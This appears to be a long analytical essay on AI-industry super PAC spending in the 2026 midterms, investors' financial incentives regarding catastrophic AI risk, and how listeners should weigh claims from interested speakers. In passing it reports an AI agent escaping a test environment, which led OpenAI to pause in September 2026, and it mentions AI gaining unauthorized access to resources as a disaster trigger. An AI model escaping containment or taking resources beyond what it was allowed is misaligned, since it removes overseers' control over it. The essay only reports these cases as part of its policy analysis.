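| Leading the Future network, raised | $80.8 million | Citation Needed, early December |
| Leading the Future network, spent on races | $37.6 million | Citation Needed, early December |
| Public First network, spent on races | $23.3 million | Citation Needed, October 22 |
| Public First network, spent on races | $26.4 million | Transformer, December 1 |
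| All AI super PACs, spent on races | $79 million | Stan, November 5 |
| All AI super PACs, spent on races | $72.3 million | Gage, November 6 |

Gage's total includes only $27.9 million for the industry's side, nearly $10 million less than Citation Needed's later figure for Leading the Future alone. The higher figure is probably more accurate. Subtracting the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election leaves about $28 million for the primaries. Adding Public First's $23.3 million gives about $51 million, and Sledge (2026) independently found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries.

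As of July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. But many of these candidates were running for safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees give modest sums to near-certain winners, which rewards friends and improves the committees' win rates. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

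Leading the Future entered three such races in November and lost all of them. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million unspent.

The Democrats Public First backed won in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, while most of its Republicans lost. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the Republican arm's spending at $7.88 million, with the largest sum, $1.49 million, going to a candidate in Texas who lost. Gage also counts Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, among the network's winning Democrats. Wiener will go to Congress, but he isn't on Transformer's list of candidates the network spent money on. Anthropic employees had given about $202,000 directly to his campaign.

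These results are weak evidence of whether voters preferred one network's policies. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Republicans who lost included some backed by each network. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes were a setback for Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's network created late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. However, the measures were not about safety rules or federal preemption. Two other committees, with money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, opposed a total of ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans, so Gage warns against crediting the committees for the losses.

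Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The largest such donor at his company was its president. Altman may have meant only that the advertisements were failing, a practical judgment that donors to both networks could have shared by then.

### Why the investors and OpenAI's president gave together

The main division in 2026 was between people at two labs, and the best-known venture investors were on OpenAI's side. If labs gained from regulation and investors lost, we would expect the labs to have campaigned together against the investors. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that the industry is split on how it wants to be regulated.

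Each group was divided. Transformer lists donations to Public First of $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, funded a separate committee that supported AI regulation. Some of Anthropic's venture backers may be among the secret donors to Public First Action.

The simplest explanation for the alliance is that Andreessen Horowitz has owned part of OpenAI and has no known stake in Anthropic. But other large shareholders in OpenAI, such as Microsoft, Thrive and Khosla, had just as much reason to protect it. By the end of March, donors other than Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and the Brockmans had given Leading the Future's main committee a combined total of only about half a million dollars. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI's competitors.

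Neither the founders nor Anthropic gave enough to prove their sincerity. The founders' gifts were small next to their possible gains, so money could still have motivated them. At a carried interest of 20%, a firm's partners earn $50 million more if their funds' profits rise by $250 million, which is 0.7% of the $35 billion that a16z managed in 2024. The two founders don't receive all of the carried interest, so they would need a somewhat larger rise to break even. Anthropic's $40 million was less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue in May.

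Agreement about the main risk from AI can hardly explain why Andreessen and Brockman have stayed allies if only Brockman takes that risk seriously. Andreessen has ridiculed the idea that people could lose control of AI. On November 30, 2026, Brockman signed a proposal to limit how capable AI may become, partly because of that danger. He had made his gifts more than a year earlier and may have changed his mind since then.

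The wish for a single set of national rules fits the evidence best. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, five months before Leading the Future launched, and a16z has long argued that Congress, not the states, should make any rules for developers. That wish also explains why the network's biggest target was a state law's author. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reached much the same conclusion in July, describing an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

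Supporters of a single national rulebook can still disagree about what it should contain. Anthropic would accept a national law in place of state ones if the law was strong enough. OpenAI now wants mandatory testing for a handful of frontier labs, while a16z objects to rules that cover only a handful of companies. If Congress took up a bill like the one OpenAI describes, Brockman and the founders of a16z would have good reason to fund opposite sides.

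## What investors themselves stand to lose in a catastrophe

If AI killed everyone, venture investors and their families would die too. Investors' defenders can therefore argue that they would not play down the danger, because no return is worth dying for. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) answers a similar argument about people who deploy AI. It argues that deployers may knowingly take the risk, because their own expected loss can be small compared with the benefit and because someone else might take the same risk if they refused.

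An investor's fear of loss is a fairly good safeguard against a scandal at one company, but a poor one against a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth. Whether it helps protect anyone from extinction depends on how much money she has at stake, how highly she values her life, and when her investment pays out.

### A scandal at one company

When a startup's product harms its customers, they leave and its shares lose value. That hurts the founder, who has most of her wealth in the company, far more than it hurts a fund with a hundred holdings.

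Some accidents hurt a whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the public blamed every nuclear operator after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A fund with shares in a dozen AI companies would lose money on all of them after a similar AI accident. It therefore has a stronger incentive to prevent one than a founder does, because the founder keeps the whole benefit of cutting corners and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

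But the wish to protect an industry's reputation can lead companies to hide its dangers as well as reduce them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The same wish led American operators to set up an inspection body that Trout considers unusually effective. An investor who owns many AI companies loses money from public alarm as well as from accidents, and may find it cheaper to prevent alarm by playing down a danger than by reducing it.

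### A disaster that survivors can sue over

Shareholders don't have to pay their company's debts. If a company owes more in damages than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the shareholders lose what their shares were worth and nothing more. Without this rule, called limited liability, few people would invest in companies they do not run. The rule also creates the judgment-proof problem. A company that owns A and causes harm H pays at most

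min(A, H),

so its owners have no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds A.

Suppose an accident at a lab worth $60 billion would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion safety measure would make the accident one percentage point less likely. The measure would save the public $10 billion on average but the lab's owners only $600 million, so the owners would lose money by paying for it. A venture fund with 1% of the shares would bear $20 million of the cost to avoid an expected loss of $6 million.

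The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out that companies disregard any liability beyond what they can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal tools, finds this problem particularly acute among young companies with little money. Large labs could also face liability they can't pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any AI company could pay.

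In 2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion legal judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed new money from investors, who might have pulled out instead. Now that it has gone public, Anthropic could probably survive a judgment of that size.

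*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommended mandatory insurance largely to overcome the judgment-proof problem. By 2025 Trout had concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter at least as much, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is an intuition, and it is weak evidence about disasters fifty times as large. Trout still favors an insurance mandate. He works for a company that insures AI, so he too has a financial interest in his conclusion, although his employer did not fund the research.

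#### Making labs pay for one another

Friedman proposes that when a lab cannot pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If a lab caused $200 billion of damage and could pay only $60 billion, a competitor with a 25% share would owe $35 billion of the remaining $140 billion.

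Labs would then have a reason to watch each other and to share safety tools. They might also grow careless, knowing that competitors would help pay. Friedman would address this mainly by making the responsible lab pay everything it can first. He concedes that bankrupting it could be a mistake if, say, it was close to a breakthrough in safety.

The nuclear industry is a discouraging precedent. In 1975, Congress made all US nuclear plant operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one of their plants. Trout notes that the operators set up no effective system for policing each other until the Three Mile Island accident four years later. They owed money only after an accident, so the cost may have seemed distant and easy to ignore.

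A venture fund with shares in several labs would lose on all of them if one failed badly, so it would have a reason to ask about safety even at labs it doesn't own. Friedman also suggests exempting the labs' safety agreements from antitrust law. But a fund that backs newcomers would have reason to object, because established labs could use such agreements to keep newcomers out.

#### Catastrophe bonds

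Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. Bond buyers put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The lab pays the buyers a high yearly return. If a predefined disaster occurs, the money goes toward the damage and the buyers lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back.

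The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract bond buyers, so a lab would pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. Labs with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The proposal projects that the market will grow to several billion dollars, which is far less than a catastrophe could cost.

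The bond contract also has to define a disaster. Relying on a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it might not indicate a real catastrophe. AI shares would probably fall at the same time as the bonds, so some bond buyers would also want to bet against technology stocks.

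If such a market existed, its prices would reflect how people with money at stake judge the danger, and neither venture firms nor labs would control those prices. However, the prices would reflect only the risk of disasters that leave someone alive to collect, because a bond buyer has no financial reason to charge for the chance that everyone dies.

### The investor's calculation for extinction

Nobody can sue after extinction, so an investor's only private reason to prevent it is what she would lose herself. Suppose she will earn V if no catastrophe occurs, and the probability of a catastrophe is p. A proposed rule would cut her earnings by a fraction c and lower the probability by d. Her expected earnings are

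(1 − p)V without the rule, and (1 − p + d)(1 − c)V with it.

Counting money alone, she gains from the rule only if

d > c(1 − p) / (1 − c).

If p is 10% and c is 5%, the rule must lower the risk by more than 4.7 percentage points, or nearly half, for the investor to earn more on average. These inputs, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. A rule that lowered the risk from 10% to 6% would do enormous good but would still lower her average earnings.

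She also wants to live. If L is the amount of money she considers her own life to be worth, the condition becomes

d > c(1 − p)V / ((1 − c)V + L).

If V is $100 million and L is $50 million, the bar falls from 4.7 percentage points to 3.1. The table applies the same formula to other people, keeping p at 10% and c at 5%.

| Person | Money at stake (V) | Value of own life (L) | Reduction in risk needed |
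|---|---|---|---|
| Venture partner, counting money alone | $100 million | $0 | 4.7 points |
| Venture partner, counting her life | $100 million | $50 million | 3.1 points |
| Founder of a leading lab | $10 billion | $50 million | 4.7 points |
| Lab employee with some shares | $2 million | $10 million | 0.8 points |
| Saver with a little AI stock | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.005 points |

The more money people have at stake relative to the value they put on their lives, the less their own survival affects the result. Diversification protects a venture fund from the failure of one company, but it doesn't protect an investor from dying in a catastrophe.

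The $50 million figure is a guess and may be much too low. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) explains why rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives. More spending adds little to their satisfaction, but they would lose many comfortable years by dying. Take an investor with forty years to live who spends ten times the American average. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, her life is worth about $130 million to her under Jones's formulas, and the partner's bar falls to 2 points. If her satisfaction levels off more sharply, as economists often assume, her life is worth about $1.1 billion to her and the bar is 0.4 points. Fear of death would strongly limit the risks such an investor would take for profit, provided she believes the danger is real.

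That effect can disappear if the catastrophe comes later. The formula assumes that it would come before she gets her money. If she expects to collect and enjoy the money first, she would lose only her life in a catastrophe, and she gains from the rule only if d exceeds cV/L. With L at $50 million, that threshold is 10 percentage points, so even a rule that removed the entire 10% danger would only let her break even. Partners in a fund that returns its money in ten years therefore have little financial reason to prevent a disaster they expect in fifteen.

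### What the same reduction is worth to everyone else

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $33 trillion for 330 million Americans. Removing the same risk is worth about $1.45 million to the partner with $100 million at stake and a life valued at $50 million.

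If a rule cost the owners of AI companies $500 billion in total, it would have to lower the risk by only 0.015 percentage points to be worthwhile for the public, not counting what customers would lose. If owners keep just 2% of the value of AI, as in the Nordhaus estimate that Andreessen cites, the total cost including customers' losses might be $25 trillion, which would raise the public's threshold to about 0.8 points. The partner's threshold of 3.1 points is still four times as high. But an investor with a threshold of 0.4 points could want a rule that falls short of the public's 0.8, so private incentives do not always favor too little caution.

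The method of valuing a reduction in risk comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones begins with the $100,000 that an average American would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Since the danger may be spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. The spending might not work, however, so his model includes its effectiveness. If s is the share of income to spend, then

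s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. Multiplying deliberately low figures for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%) by a value of life of 180 years gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. When he ran the model ten million times with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His calculation counts only people alive today, and including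 future generations would raise the figure.

The precision is misleading, since nobody has measured the risk of extinction or how much spending would reduce it. The value of a life is also debatable. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, mentions Judy Chevalier's argument that society's spending on preventing asteroid impacts implies a value nearer $750,000. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth about $2.5 trillion to Americans, still far more than any investor's own share. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) concedes that expected values are hard to use when the probabilities are unknown, but defends cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

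Governments could try to charge labs for the danger in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts. If each percentage point of extinction risk is valued at $33 trillion, a run that added a hundredth of a point would owe $330 billion. A fee that covered the full danger could amount to a ban, and labs would fight hard over the estimates. Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that are related to much larger dangers. Trout doubts that judges and juries could estimate that relationship consistently.

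### Why an investor might still oppose the rule

An investor can consistently oppose a rule she thinks would barely lower the risk of catastrophe. Andreessen, who dismisses the idea that AI could decide to kill people, would put both the risk and the rule's effect on it near zero. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might also oppose the rule, because she expects it to push development into a country with weaker safeguards and so raise the risk. The calculation is an argument only against investors who oppose a rule they believe would greatly reduce the risk.

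AI might also save lives, which is Andreessen's reason for opposing delay. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. With the two levels of caution he considers most plausible, the answers are 4.9% and 1.9%. If AI also halved death rates, they would rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra wealth soon stops adding much to a person's satisfaction, but a lower risk of dying from cancer helps her survive as much as an equal reduction in her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

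Gains that large make any rule that causes a long delay harder to justify. If AI medicine would halve a 1% yearly chance of dying, a one-year delay lowers a person's chance of survival by half a percentage point, so the rule must lower the risk of extinction by more than that to leave people safer. Rules that require a safety plan or an audit need not delay medicine by anywhere near a year.

People with little aversion to risk would accept far more danger. Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable to people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption. In slides for a July 2025 talk, he added, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" He offered no evidence, but venture firms do look for founders who take large risks.

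### If one investor holds back

An investor who refuses to fund a lab gives up her profit but hardly changes the danger, because another investor will probably take her place. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* makes a similar point about workers and companies, arguing that competition could keep them all building a dangerous system even if each recognized the danger and would give up a good deal of money to reduce it.

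This excuse works for investing but not for lobbying. If an investor's support makes a rule one percentage point more likely to pass, she gets one-hundredth of its expected benefit and pays one-hundredth of its expected cost, so the size of her influence doesn't affect whether she should want the rule. The rule would also bind her competitors, so she can consistently support it while saying that she would be foolish to hold back alone.

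Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how competitors can have an incentive to race even when they share an enormous risk. Two competitors each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its cost cancels out when each compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, is safe 90% of the time, and leaves the follower a tenth of the market. Each competitor prefers to lead once the market is worth about $14 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion, deployment has a positive expected value only when the market is worth more than about $136 billion. Between those amounts, both race even though the expected result is a loss.

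The result assumes that the other competitor will deploy anyway and at the same risk. If waiting gives both competitors time to make the system safer, or leads the other to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, but OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after a much smaller incident, is some evidence against this.

Investors can take the danger seriously and still overlook their combined effect on it. In the main model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), investors allow for the chance that misbehaving AI will damage the whole economy, but each treats that chance as fixed. Together they build too much AI capacity, which raises the chance of damage, so a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. With two industries, however, a limit on AI investment could make things worse.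 More AI in one industry can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which gives the AI making that product a stronger incentive to do its intended work.

### Lab executives face the same calculation

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that several lab executives say openly that their technology could kill everyone. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 25%. An executive who believes this and owns billions of dollars in shares is in much the same position as the founder in the table, whose threshold hardly falls when their own survival is counted.

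Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Altman said in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so any reduction in the danger should have been enough reason for him to stop, yet he kept building. He may have expected great benefits for other people, wanted influence, or thought that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Musk has given the last reason for his own work on AI and robots: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant."

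Some executives also believe that their own lab is safer than its competitors. Executives at every lab could believe this, though at most one lab can be the safest. In Tan's model, the belief makes executives want to deploy sooner, and the effect grows with their fear of a catastrophe. Jones described the same reasoning to Gilson, speaking as a lab deciding whether to race: "maybe I'm safer than the other people."

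Unlike most investors, a lab's chief executive can reduce the danger directly, without waiting for a law, by delaying a release or moving researchers to safety work. A fund with 1% of the lab can ask questions and sell its shares. "Somebody else will do it" is therefore a weaker excuse for the executive than for the people who fund her. But she may also lose more than an investor by holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to less cautious competitors. An investor may own shares in those competitors too.

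## What a financial interest says about a claim

Suppose a state legislator with no training in machine learning has to vote on an AI safety bill. A venture investor tells her the bill is unnecessary, and a lab's chief executive tells her the danger is real. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophy article on how laypeople should choose between disagreeing specialists, lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each side presents, how many other experts agree with each side, the credentials and ratings other experts have given the speakers, the speakers' interests and biases, and how often the speakers have been right before.

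If a layperson has excellent evidence that one speaker is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks she may trust the second speaker more. In the AI debate both speakers usually have money at stake, so she has to estimate how much each one's interest affects what they say.

### Doubting a speaker and rejecting a claim

Rejecting a claim just because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy, which philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within legal limits. The studies may be sound even though the industrialists benefit from the result.

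A speaker's interest matters when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, separates the truth of a claim, which doesn't depend on who makes it, from the support that a speaker's word gives it. A conflict of interest weakens that support, so the listener should look for corroboration, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

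If a speaker offers an argument whose premises a listener can check, the speaker's finances don't affect whether the conclusion follows. They do matter if the listener has to trust the speaker to have mentioned all the relevant facts. An investor could truthfully list ten startups that a rule would hurt and leave out the ones it would help.

Aikin warns that people tend to find a speaker's character relevant when they disagree with him and irrelevant when they agree, much as sports fans notice more fouls by the other team. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses how what a speaker says can also change how reliable he seems. A legislator who already thinks AI is harmless might distrust a lab executive because of his warning, and then dismiss the warning because she distrusts him. She can guard against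 this by deciding how far to trust each speaker before she hears him.

### How far a statement should move a listener

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a statement should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if it is false).

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so after one statement the odds equal the ratio.

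Suppose an investor would say "this rule is unnecessary" 95% of the time if it were unnecessary and 90% of the time if it were needed. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, so hearing him say it raises a listener's belief that the rule is unnecessary from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose a speaker would make an admission against his own interest 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. That ratio is 6, so hearing the admission raises a 50% belief that it is true to about 86%. The table also shows what the listener should believe if each speaker stays silent.

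| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor says the rule is unnecessary | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The investor does not say so | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| The speaker makes the costly admission | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| The speaker does not make it | 70% | 95% | 42% |

These percentages are illustrative. The investor's predictable statement is almost worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence against him. The listener would learn more from his silence, because he rarely stays silent when he could object. Her initial estimate matters too. If she had thought the admitted danger only 10% likely, the admission would raise her estimate to 40%.

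Goldman cites a comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, and studies with drug company sponsors 5% of the time. If the nonprofit studies were always right, both groups examined similar drugs, and the company studies never criticized a drug unfairly, then a company study with no unfavorable conclusion should raise a reader's confidence in the drug only from 62% to 65%. An unfavorable one would lower it to zero. In practice, companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap could overstate the bias.

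People seem to reason in roughly this way without doing the arithmetic. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) ran three experiments on a form of ad hominem that condemns an idea because Hitler favored it. Participants' judgments of the argument responded to the probabilities in the formula. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner use the same approach to account for a source's reliability, which traditional methods of evaluating arguments ignore.

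### Statements against interest

Courts have long given special treatment to statements that harm the speaker's own interests. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning secondhand reports of what somebody said outside court, but *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to her finances or legal position at the time that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

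Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Mythos may have helped bring on the export controls of June. But a statement against interest must be against the speaker's interest "when made", so the announcement qualifies only if Anthropic could foresee such a loss at the time.

How much a statement reveals about the speaker's beliefs also depends on the audience. The committee that drafted the rule noted that a suspect in custody who confesses and implicates somebody else may want to "curry favor with the authorities". The same words to an acquaintance would easily qualify as a statement against interest. A lab executive who warns senators about AI is speaking to people who may regulate his company, and he may want to look responsible. The same warning in a private message to a colleague would be better evidence of what he believes.

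A speaker can also mix remarks that go against their financial interest with remarks that serve it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy announcement, for example, combined a request for government power to block dangerous models, possibly including its own, with two requests that would hold back its Chinese competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) requires judges to test each remark separately. Likewise, the request that could hurt Anthropic doesn't make the other two more credible.

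Even an admission that costs the speaker a lot of money shows only what she believes. An executive might always say what she thinks but have poor judgment. Suppose she would think her model dangerous 80% of the time if it were, and 50% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is then 1.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it should raise a reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 50% to only 62%.

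### Warnings that may also advertise

When a lab says its own product could be catastrophic, it is often unclear whether the warning serves its financial interest. The warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it may also persuade investors that the product is immensely powerful or a government that the company deserves protection.

Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* raises this possibility about Anthropic's report on what the company called the first "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity, found that the report lacked the details that the best incident reports include. Nonzero adds that Anthropic blamed Chinese state actors and has cited the Chinese threat as a reason for Washington to support large US AI companies. The attack may have happened as Anthropic described, but the company's financial interest is a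 good reason to ask for the missing details.

A listener who doesn't know whether warnings help or hurt a lab can still use the formula. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lab that loses by warning would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't. Suppose also that a lab that gains by warning would warn 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% if it weren't. She averages the two chances of a warning if the danger is real, weighting them by how likely she thinks each kind of interest is. She does the same for the chances if the danger isn't real, then divides the first average by the second.

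| Chance, before the warning, that the lab gains by warning | Belief in the danger after the warning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 51% |

A small suspicion that the lab gains by warning makes the warning much less informative. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it gains, the result is 57%, far closer to 51% than to 86%, because labs that gain from warnings issue so many more of them. Hearing a warning should therefore also make her more suspicious. In this case, the chance that the lab gains by warning rises from 50% to 84%.

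The content of a warning can reduce this uncertainty. A lab risks little by saying that future models could be dangerous, and the statement may impress investors. Advertising is a less likely motive when a lab describes a specific failure in a product it is selling, in enough detail for customers to cancel and regulators to act. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is more persuasive than a warning alone because the company lost working time on its best models, although the agent's escape from a test environment also showed how capable the agent was.

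The person who speaks for a lab may not share its shareholders' interest. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors, yet let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. A warning that lowers the share price hurts those investors, but it may do very little harm to those individuals and could even strengthen the case for letting them overrule the investors.

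### Positions on rules

Endorsing a rule that binds it can cost a lab little, even though the lab seems to be speaking against its interest. If the rule would cost the lab $20 million a year and the endorsement makes it one percentage point more likely to pass, the endorsement costs $200,000 a year on average. A lab might pay that to look responsible, even if it thought the rule useless.

OpenAI gave up little when Altman called in 2023 for a license that Congress was unlikely to create, as did Anthropic when it endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did. Suppose a lab would endorse a bill like that 60% of the time if it were worthwhile and 40% if it weren't. A listener who thought the bill had a 50% chance of being worthwhile should then raise that to 60%, so the endorsement is weak evidence.

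Investors who oppose a rule usually have a financial interest in doing so even when they look impartial because the rule exempts most of their companies. The rule may still threaten the rare company that earns them a large return, or their startups' supply of open-weight models. Anyone who counted only the exempt startups would have given Andreessen Horowitz's testimony on SB 1047 too much weight. Support for such a rule from an investor with similar holdings deserves more weight than opposition.

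The incentives of a lab investor who also funds safety research are harder to judge. She gives up money, and the researchers might find problems that lower the value of her shares, though their work might also make the lab's products easier to sell. Her donations are still fair evidence that she thinks AI is dangerous. They are much weaker evidence for a claim that her own lab is the careful one, since that claim would raise the value of her shares.

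### When many people agree

Researchers who depend on that investor's grants may repeat her opinion without adding to the evidence for it. Goldman explains this with the example of a guru and his followers. If a follower is as likely to repeat the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. This holds even if the guru is usually right.

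Suppose one founder's objection to a bill has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and moves a listener from 50% to 60%. If a second founder has read the bill independently and his objection has the same ratio, the two together move her to 69%. If he merely trusted the first founder, she should stay at 60%. The number of signatures on the open letters for and against SB 1047 therefore matters less than how many signers would have refused if their letter had been wrong. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, but he agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea.

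Disagreement between interested parties can be more useful than agreement. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when a decision-maker can do well by listening to people who all want something from her. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize one result for cases where speakers may withhold facts but the decision-maker can verify whatever they tell her. She learns the whole truth if, whatever it is, at least one speaker wants it known.

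AI policy often fails to meet that condition. Investors and labs both want cheap training data, so neither has much reason to reveal facts that would help authors and publishers. A lab's competitors might want to publicize its worst safety test results, but they don't have them. The legislator can partly make up for this by suspecting bad results when a lab could easily publish reassuring ones and doesn't.

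### When the belief came before the money

Nonzero suggests that Andreessen's income may shape his thinking, and quotes Upton Sinclair's line about how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But people who already think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it, so most investors would call it safe even if money had never changed anyone's mind.

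Suppose that 60% of well-informed people would think AI safe if it were safe, and 40% would think so if it weren't. Of those who think it safe, 20% become AI investors, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose also that everyone is honest. Then 94% of investors would call AI safe if it were safe, and 87% would if it weren't.

| Who speaks | Belief that AI is safe after hearing "safe" | Belief that AI is safe after hearing "dangerous" |
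|---|---|---|
| A well-informed person chosen at random | 60% | 40% |
| An honest AI investor | 52% | 32% |

Both rows start from 50%. A listener learns almost as little from the honest investor's reassurance as from the self-interested investor's in the earlier example, but more from the honest investor's warning than from a randomly chosen person's. The same reasoning applies to people who joined a lab's safety team because they feared AI. Their warnings are predictable, so a listener learns more when one of them decides the danger is small.

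If an investor bought shares because of an opinion she already held, making her sell them would not change that opinion. A record of what she thought before she invested could show that the shares did not cause it. But she would still be one of the people who invested because of their opinions.

### What a listener can check without trusting the speaker

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can. A statement can change from one to the other. In 2001 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts who repeatedly get such predictions right earn trust that doesn't depend on their motives.

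Forecasts about a bill's effects can be checked in the same way if the bill becomes law. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. Listeners can check similar predictions about SB 53, because it became law.

Anyone can check a claim about a bill against its text. The text of SB 1047 showed that Andreessen Horowitz's letter was wrong about who counted as a developer but right about the wording of the shutdown duty. The firm had the same financial interest in both statements, and a reader who checked them against the bill could ignore that interest.

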